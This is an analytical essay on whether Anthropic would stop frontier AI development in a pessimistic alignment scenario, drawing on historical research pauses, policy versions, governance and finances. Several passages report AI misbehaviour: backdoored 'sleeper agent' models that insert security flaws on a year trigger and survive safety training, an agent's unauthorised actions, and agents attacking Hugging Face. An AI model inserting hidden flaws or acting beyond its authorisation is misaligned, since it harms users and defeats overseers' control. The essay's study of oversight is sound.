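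In October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories that year, the American government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread between mammals. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop, and it had no power over work that other countries paid for. Officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017, and by early 2019 they had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

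Officials let the funding pause lapse after deciding that review could make the risk acceptable, although nobody had shown that the experiments could not cause a pandemic. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) list the 2014 pause among the reasons to doubt that scientists can regulate themselves, but they still think self-regulation is feasible, citing the history of the recombinant DNA rules.

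### How frontier AI compares

The table sets the cases beside frontier AI in the pessimistic scenario.

| Case | Who had to stop | Evidence of danger | Substitute | Cost of warning or stopping | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few large producers, then many small ones | Measured damage by 1988 | Yes, after about five years | Low for DuPont | A treaty and national laws |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories in many countries | Possible harm, none observed | Safer versions of the experiments | Months of delay, and lost credit for Mertz | None at first, then control of funding |
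| Fission papers | A few laboratories | Theory and early experiments | Sharing results privately | Possible loss of credit and funding | None in 1939, journal editors in 1940 |
| Dangerous viruses | A small research field | Experiments on ferrets and laboratory accidents | Safer methods for some questions | Delayed research | None in 2012, control of funding from 2014 |
| Frontier AI | A handful of leading developers, and others able to catch up | Real incidents, but no agreement that alignment is impossible | Only weaker or narrower AI | Most of a company's expected growth | No binding halt |

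Frontier AI looks most like CFCs in its number of leading producers, but having few rivals was not enough in 1939. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing the most important experiment, and they still failed to agree. In the CFC case, a treaty bound DuPont and its main rivals, and they could all make money from substitutes.

The treaty also needed the support of countries that had done little to cause the problem. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs, and developing countries did not want to pay for a transition that others had made necessary. In 1990 the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help the developing ones. A halt to AI might require similar help for countries that had hoped to benefit from more capable systems.

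The evidence of danger from AI is closer to the evidence about recombinant DNA in 1974, when scientists were worried about harm that had not happened. They were willing to stop because they were giving up only a few experiments for a short time. DuPont had much more to give up, and it did not stop when its own scientists forecast damage to the ozone layer in 1986. It waited until others had measured the damage. That delay was survivable because the ozone layer thinned gradually and could recover. If AI developers wait for measured damage, people might already have lost control of AI by then.

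The chemists who warned about CFCs did not make them, so people could learn of the danger without having to trust DuPont. Szilard's position was closer to Anthropic's, since he was working on the technology he feared and people questioned his motives. But he lacked the standing to persuade the French, whereas Anthropic has plenty of standing but also a large financial interest. Breit's success is another reason for independent scientists to give the warning too.

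The biggest difference is that CFCs had a substitute. People could still have refrigerators without CFCs, and DuPont could sell the replacement chemicals at a higher price. In the pessimistic scenario, AI companies would have no safe replacement to sell, only the models they already sell. CFCs also made up just 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas Anthropic would be giving up the future of its main business.

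A ban on CFCs would have been much harder to maintain without substitutes, because people would still have wanted refrigerators and producers could have profited from supplying them. The other pauses were short. Geneticists waited seven months, flu researchers about a year, and the American government 38 months. None of the four cases involved competitors permanently giving up a valuable technology they could not replace.

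## Would Anthropic stop its own work?

Six months after publishing its plan for the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic promised in its own rules to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Since then it has voluntarily paused or delayed some of its work, and Amodei has made a new promise in one clause of an essay.

### The first promise

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards. The company promised that if the models advanced faster than the safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards caught up.

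This commitment applied whatever rivals did, with one exception. Anthropic wrote that in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen its rules, but only in consultation with governments.

Such a promise suits a world where alignment cannot be solved. If nobody can build adequate safeguards for some level of capability, Anthropic never meets its own conditions for ending the pause, so the pause continues without anyone at the company first having to conclude that alignment is impossible.

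Anthropic kept the commitment in version 2.0 (October 2024) but added a second exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the overall risk. If it did, it would have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the American government to act.

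The company loosened other parts of the policy too. In 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to withstand.

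*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, describes these changes as a gradient on which "every step happened at a higher valuation", but Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that this would have been true of almost any change. The essay also cites stronger evidence from SaferAI, an independent group that grades how AI developers manage risk. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week of the October 2024 version because the company had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones. It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later.

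| Version | In force from | When Anthropic would stop or delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The same, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a less careful rival crosses a threshold |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | If Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched |

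### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. The danger to the world depends on what every frontier developer does, so one company cannot remove it by stopping. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

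Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, made the same case to Time. He said that stopping training at Anthropic while its competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote on LessWrong that he had pushed for it for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had made binding commitments.

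Their argument follows the logic of the two-company game, in which a company gains nothing by stopping while its rival continues. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it under pressure. But anyone deciding whether to believe a later promise will notice that Anthropic promised to pause whatever its rivals did, then withdrew that promise once it began to look as though it might have to pause alone.

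### What version 3.0 would require in a pessimistic world

Anthropic retained some conditional promises in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In a pessimistic world it would never have that argument. But the obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the delay would last only as long as the lead, which for an American frontier developer is rarely more than a few months.

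The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that its own risk is contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors or delay until it can. If alignment is unsolvable, no competitor could truthfully show this, so the condition would never be met. Anthropic also promised that if a competitor had a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to do so, but would not necessarily delay in the meantime.

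The appendix would require Anthropic to wait longer in one case. If every rival had verifiably halted, Anthropic would have clear evidence that none of them would soon build a highly capable model, and the first promise would oblige it to wait for as long as they did. In practice this is a conditional commitment, although Anthropic does not present it as one, and it depends entirely on verification.

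Outsiders can't easily tell whether the first promise already applies. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, a finding for which Tech Trenches gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That resembles two years of progress in one, but METR used a different baseline and measured the pace of the whole company, including its people and computing power. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the definition.

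The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead despite the risks, and they explain their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. If they rely heavily on "marginal" risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger other companies have already created, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The report must then also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This requirement, which applies when Anthropic has decided to continue, is the closest thing in version 3.0 to a procedure for sounding the alarm.

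### Does the reason for continuing survive?

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone assumes that it matters who builds advanced AI. If only careful developers can make it safe, the world is better off with a careful company in the lead. In the pessimistic scenario, a careful company fails too, and a catastrophe caused by Anthropic would be as bad as one caused by anyone else.

Even if alignment proves unsolvable, care would still have some value. Better safeguards would prevent criminals from misusing weaker models, and a careful company, unlike a careless one, might recognise the last safe model and refuse to build the next. The second benefit depends on Anthropic actually stopping.

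Anthropic has two other reasons to continue. It has argued from the beginning that researchers need frontier models to study the most serious dangers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described this in 2023 as the paradox at the heart of the company. Anthropic also wants to influence its rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which they copy Anthropic's responsible practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

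In a pessimistic world, no safety practice would be good enough, so only influence over the decision to halt would matter. The argument that Anthropic must train stronger models to gather evidence about their dangers has also weakened since 2023, when models were not capable enough to show most of the behaviour that researchers feared. By late 2026 Anthropic had models that could break into other organisations' networks and help build their own successors. It could study those for years without training anything stronger.

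Suppose, for illustration, that there is a fixed chance each year that the world agrees to a halt, until someone builds a dangerous system and the chance disappears. Suppose also that someone will build that system in four years if Anthropic stops its work, but in three if it continues, because of the extra competition. Continuing would then leave the world one less year to agree to a halt.

| Anthropic's choice | Yearly chance of a halt | Years available | Chance of a halt in time |
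|---|---|---|---|
| Continues, with little influence | 10% | 3 | 27% |
| Continues, with more influence | 12% | 3 | 32% |
| Stops, and people soon forget | 8% | 4 | 28% |
| Stops, and people take notice | 12% | 4 | 40% |

Continuing makes sense only if it raises the yearly chance by enough to make up for the lost year. The last row allows for the possibility that stopping is itself the most persuasive thing Anthropic could do. Giving up its main business would be a much costlier signal than any essay, but Anthropic could do it only once, and a competitor might take over its customers within weeks.

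On their own, evidence and influence could justify never stopping. The next model will always provide better evidence than the last, and a company at the frontier will always have more influence than one that has left it. Both reasons would keep applying until the next model caused the catastrophe. To rely on them without continuing forever, a company would have to set a stopping point in advance, such as a capability level beyond which it would not train or a set of failed experiments after which it would stop, and Anthropic has published neither.

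### "We would stop"

Amodei's statement of 30 November 2026 goes further than version 3.0. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no condition about rivals or the size of Anthropic's lead.

The promise is consistent with the policy's reasoning, which no longer supports continuing once careful development is hopeless. But Anthropic has not written the promise into the policy, and Amodei leaves open the same questions as the 2023 plan did: whose belief counts, how sure they would have to be, and whether "stop" covers research and internal use as well as new training runs.

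In 2023, according to Olah, Anthropic's staff on average considered the three scenarios about equally likely, and they went on building larger models. So Anthropic would presumably stop only if it put the probability of the pessimistic scenario well above a third, but nobody has said how far above.

thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects that he would find out if it couldn't and would then stop. The objection is serious because the company's own research shows how easily a failure can pass without anyone drawing that conclusion.

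In 2023, a Vox reporter watched Hubinger describe a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and test whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer. Hubinger replied that a reassuring result would be hard to interpret because "you don't know if you just didn't try hard enough to get deception".

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. A pessimist could read this as the pattern Anthropic said it would look for, in which a technique works less well as models grow. Within months, though, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple test of such a model's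 internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave. The pessimistic reading and the continued research were both reasonable, but if each failure leads to another technique worth trying, the company may never reach a point where it has clearly failed.

The people doing the judging are also self-selected. Employees who lose hope can resign, as Coxon did, so those who remain will on average be more hopeful than those who left. This effect has limits, since Hubinger stayed and senior staff reportedly worry more than junior ones. Amodei would find it hardest to change his mind quietly, because he has told customers, governments and shareholders that AI can be made safe and would have to tell them all that he was wrong.

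### What Anthropic has paused

Anthropic has interrupted its work at least twice since the summer of 2026, after holding back Mythos Preview that spring. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed this about a month later, after OpenAI announced its own pause.

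The second interruption was a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. He considers six weeks substantial because American rivals are so close together, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI.

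Anthropic is using the time in several ways. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the main ones:

- more than 100 further employees, including some senior technical leaders, are moving to safety and security projects, after dozens who moved earlier;
- new, highly restricted groups of computers will train and run the most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal;
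- staff have fixed more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems and are replacing outside software with their own;
- researchers are improving the training data and tasks, and will assess major new training methods for safety before using them.

A hundred people is only about 2% of a workforce of 5,300, but many of them come from the teams that make models more capable, so the effect on research is probably larger than 2%. Most of the work protects models from theft, which won't help establish whether alignment is solvable, and Anthropic expects to resume when the work is done.

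The delay also leaves much of Anthropic's work unaffected. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use all the current models. Anthropic released updated versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, a pause Amodei called one of its "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes the pause more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

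In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He calls the rule an experiment. It would allow up to 26 generations of models a year, compared with about four to six under the wait he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

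### What outsiders can verify

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. This is Tech Trenches' main complaint, along with the fact that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The blogger also notes that nobody has been named to check the 14-day rule or to judge whether an experiment counts as safety work. That could be hard to judge, because a new training method that makes a model easier to monitor might also make it more capable.

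Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A company can face lawsuits and penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did delay the work. It listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later Amodei presented the same decision to the public as an example for the industry.

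Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his essay, to close at $106.45. The rise doesn't show whether investors reward a company for slowing down or doubt that it has. They had known about the delay since October, and the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy them. Tech Trenches reports that the rise was about 7% that morning. At most, the rise shows that investors did not consider the six-week delay a serious loss, and they would react very differently to a stop with no end date.

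Embedded evaluators could confirm future delays by checking the training schedule, noting when a run starts and searching the logs for forbidden uses of a new model. But thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic could make its next pause easier to check by announcing in advance the start date and the conditions for resuming, then letting an evaluator publish whether it kept to them.

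### Who could order a stop

As chief executive, Amodei could halt training himself. The harder cases are those where he and others disagree about whether to stop.

The seven co-founders control the largest block of votes through Founder LLC, a company that holds a single special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it. A majority decides, so any four founders can determine the result of an ordinary shareholder vote. But shareholders don't vote on training runs, which are up to the executives and, above them, the board.

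The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. If its trustees concluded that Anthropic had to stop and Amodei disagreed, they could replace those directors, and the new majority could replace him. The trust has had this majority only since April 2026. In a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, asked whether it really elects most of the board and answered "kinda."

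The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees have their own class of shares, which vote only on special matters and are weighted mainly in proportion to the stock each person has pledged to charity. Founders with employee support could therefore continue or stop work against the trustees' wishes. thezvi sees the trust as a sound governance body but not as a safety body.

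KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists two members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a regulated industry in which companies abandon dangerous products. Neither is an alignment researcher, so both would depend on what Anthropic's staff told them about the evidence.

A permanent stop would also have to continue after these people leave. The founders' special share disappears once enough of them have left, and the trust would then dominate. Nobody has seen how this arrangement works in a serious dispute. Anthropic itself says it has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

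### What the law and the shareholders allow

In an ordinary company, directors who gave up the main source of growth could expect shareholders to sue them for neglecting profit. Anthropic's directors have more protection because the company is a Delaware public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors who stopped work because they believed the next model might kill everyone would have a strong defence based on the last two.

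The same law would not make them stop. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no reasonable person would approve of it. A decision to continue would usually pass that test as well. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, however much danger other people are in. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares. A few wealthy investors who feared AI could therefore sue Anthropic for continuing, though they would probably lose.

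Anthropic warned investors that the structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also told them that advanced AI systems might threaten humanity's existence "if not developed and deployed responsibly", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This wording assumes that responsible development would be enough to avoid the danger, but in the pessimistic scenario it would not be.

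The business plan in the prospectus is even harder to reconcile with a promise to stop. According to thezvi, the plan's core is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company will pace its work only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that embedded evaluators are the only measure it will take alone. Anthropic had by then chosen to delay a training run alone, so its conduct was somewhat better than its stated policy.

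Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. A lasting stop would remove most of the reason to own the shares, and a collapse in their price would hurt the people making the decision. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, counting some options. They were worth about $26 billion on 30 November. He and the other founders have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, which reduces their personal loss, but a founder might still be tempted to continue the work out of a feeling that the charities need the money.

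### Contracts and staff

Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, though estimates vary with what they include. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, put its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* totals the contracts named in the prospectus at roughly $637 billion, and thezvi puts all commitments at about $800 billion.

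Even the lowest total comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, so it could keep paying as long as its customers stayed. If it alone stopped work, customers would start to leave when rivals released better models, and its bills would not shrink. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its listing in November raised $81 billion. Together that is about $213 billion, less than the $252 billion it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers.

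These debts would make a unilateral stop very expensive, but they don't forbid one. Anthropic has agreed to pay for computers, and nothing in the published accounts of the contracts requires it to train new models on them. It could use them for safety research or to serve existing customers. While it kept paying, its suppliers might also be unable to rent the same chips to a competitor, which would be a small advantage of being locked into the contracts. Money would be much less of a problem if everyone halted, since no rival could lure customers away with a better model.

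Employees could push for or against a halt. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with most staff, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches, and promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to hide strong evidence of danger, and researchers could refuse to work on the next model.

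Employees could also defeat a stop. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff. If Anthropic's leaders ended frontier research, employees who disagreed could take their skills to a rival within weeks. Many hold stock whose value would have just collapsed. The leaders would first need to convince their own researchers, who are the people best able to judge the evidence.

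### A government that wants the models

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which was using Claude, asked for the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, or to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems.

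Anthropic did not give way. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that the department cut its use of Claude and applied the label, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic went to court, and in March 2026 a federal judge blocked the label with a preliminary injunction.

The dispute is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a large loss for a principle, and they did so in the same week that version 3.0 came into force. But they could name the two uses they objected to, while a decision that alignment had failed would rest on a much less definite judgement. The loss was also bearable, since Anthropic lost only one customer, though a powerful one, and went on to have the best year in its history.

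OpenAI's deal illustrates the collective action problem that Kaplan and Karnofsky had in mind, because the government still got AI models. If Anthropic stopped developing AI, officials who wanted more capable systems could turn to OpenAI or hire Anthropic's researchers, who would no longer have frontier work to do.

They might also try to keep Anthropic working. It is easier to order a company to supply a product it already sells than to order its scientists to invent a new one, and a court might well reject an order to invent. But even the preliminary injunction against the supply-chain label took about a month, and in that time a government could put heavy pressure on a company through its contracts, export licences and foreign staff. Officials would have strong reason to do this if they thought Anthropic's warning was exaggerated and feared falling behind China, but no reason if they believed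 the warning.

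## Has Anthropic made a later halt easier or harder?

If Anthropic concludes that alignment is unsolvable, it may need a halt within months. By then, governments would need to have inspectors, monitoring equipment and a draft agreement, and the public would need to have heard the case for stopping. These preparations take years. Anthropic worked on some of them in 2026, while its critics argued that its business and public statements were making a halt harder.

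### The option to pause

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of its research the company now delegates to Claude. They argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and society could keep up.

They did not ask anyone to pause yet. A meaningful pause, they wrote, would need:

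- several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms;
- a way for each of them to verify that the others had stopped;
- rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic's 2023 plan didn't specify a trigger or a decision-maker. Favaro and Clark didn't either, but they said a credible pause requires specifying both.

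They expected verification to be harder than in nuclear arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, as an example of successful verification. But they wrote that such verification systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long."

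The Anthropic Institute, the part of the company responsible for the essay, promised to research the systems a pause would need. It also said it would bring together policymakers, researchers and rival companies over the following months and publish the results. If those meetings produce agreed rules on when a pause starts and ends, Anthropic will not have to draft them when it sounds the alarm.

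The proposal met the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reported that people in the industry and the White House were already accusing the company of using safety concerns to slow its rivals. Fortune (2026) said the main developers were unlikely to agree to a pause while three of them were preparing to sell shares. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy academics, has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI.

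Favaro and Clark proposed only a temporary pause, which suits a near-pessimistic world. But a permanent halt would need most of the same equipment and inspectors, so their preparations would still be useful if alignment proved unsolvable.

### The employees' letter

In late July, about a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing*.

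An early count by Andrew Trask, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff, gives a rough idea of where the support came from:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed it. thezvi noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

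The letter would help Anthropic in a crisis because it shows officials that many of its rivals' researchers want to be able to slow down. One reader of thezvi's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that such public statements give them cover to act. Another reader thought the letter would not change American policy, because such letters work when employees use them to put pressure on their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

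The signatories also disagree about how far to go. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed but opposes stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Anthropic would probably lose some of these allies if it called for a permanent halt.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute whose researchers drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt, welcomed the letter but thought it too mild. He objected that phrases such as "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, and argued that neither would restrain a superintelligence. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop. thezvi preferred Soares's wording but thought that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop".

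### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An agreement to halt would depend on outsiders who can see what a company is doing. In September Amodei promised to give such people permanent access, and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions that protect things like customer data and some details of model design.

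Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it would probably lose work in a long halt. If Anthropic needed someone to confirm that alignment had failed, METR, a non-profit, would be more convincing than Accenture.

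METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, came from an earlier arrangement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work on the company's pace of progress was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The reports still give some idea of what the embedded team might achieve.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as going further and reading the evidence to mean that Anthropic had crossed its threshold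 for dramatic acceleration. During a halt, inspectors would have to make judgements like these about every developer, and METR has now made some publicly about a company that gave it access.

Anthropic heavily redacted the other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and inspectors would also have to deal with secrecy like this. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, and it would also apply if Anthropic tried to prove that alignment had failed, because some of the best evidence might lie in its training methods, which it would least want rivals to see.

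### Competing in the race it may have to stop

Readers on LessWrong objected in 2023 that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic would speed up the race it might later need to stop. Amodei concedes this but thinks the "Race to the Top", in which labs compete on safety, makes up for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that rivals respond to Anthropic by racing harder on capabilities as well as on safety. He thinks this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's standards are too low.

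Anthropic's leaders have also given different answers on whether the company needs to lead. In September Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, argued, "You can't do safety from second place". In a footnote two months later, Amodei wrote that his strategy still works, but less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If he is right, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep some of its influence.

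Faster progress makes preparation harder because diplomats and engineers do not speed up with it. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. At that rate, if negotiators took two years to agree on a halt, models would progress as much in that time as they would have in 3.8 years at the old pace. METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times gives a range of 3 to 5.6 years.

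These figures don't show how much of the race Anthropic has caused. OpenAI is automating its research too, and it would have had strong reasons to do so without Anthropic. To measure Anthropic's effect, researchers would need to know how quickly its rivals would have moved if it had never existed, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic has also done some of the best preparation for a halt because it is at the frontier. METR could study the acceleration because Anthropic had the models and opened its records, and almost half of the letter's early signatures came from Anthropic's staff. Some of those employees would otherwise have worked for other developers and might have signed anyway. Still, a small lab two years behind the frontier could hardly have done as much to persuade the industry that it might need to slow down.

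### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Anthropic's public position on pausing is hard to follow. In June Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to pause. On 19 June Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, complained of a "pause-shaped hole" in Amodei's policy essay of that month. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

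The statements can be reconciled. A pause may be infeasible today because nobody has built the verification systems that Favaro and Clark want, and a person can prepare for something he hopes never to do. But legislators are unlikely to compare the two texts that carefully, and if Anthropic later asks for a halt, its opponents can quote its chief executive against it.

His words may also help make a halt infeasible. In the two-company game, each company stops only if it is confident enough that the other will too. When the head of a leading company says stopping is infeasible, other developers have less reason to expect his company or any other to stop.

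Amodei has also criticised some of the people who would be his allies in seeking a halt. In January 2026 he warned against "doomerism", which he called a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and said that some of its voices had called for extreme actions without enough evidence. thezvi argued in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this criticism narrows the range of actions people can propose without seeming unreasonable. If alignment is unsolvable, Anthropic will have to propose a halt, which is one of the most extreme actions in that range.

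Amodei's caution has some advantages. OpenAI endorsed a letter about pacing and might well have refused to endorse one about stopping. People would also learn more from a call for a pause if it came from Amodei, after years of resisting one, than if it came from a lifelong campaigner. His reversal would be good evidence that he had come to believe in the danger. It would be weaker evidence that a halt could work, and he would have to explain what had changed since he called one infeasible.

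### The cost of waiting for proof

Anthropic planned to gather evidence first and call for a halt afterwards. The evidence improves as models become more capable, but stopping also becomes more expensive. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its last valuation before the June proposal, according to Fortune. When its shares began trading in November, the market valued it at more than $2 trillion. The investors who would lose from a halt then had about twice as much at stake as five months earlier, and there were many more of them.

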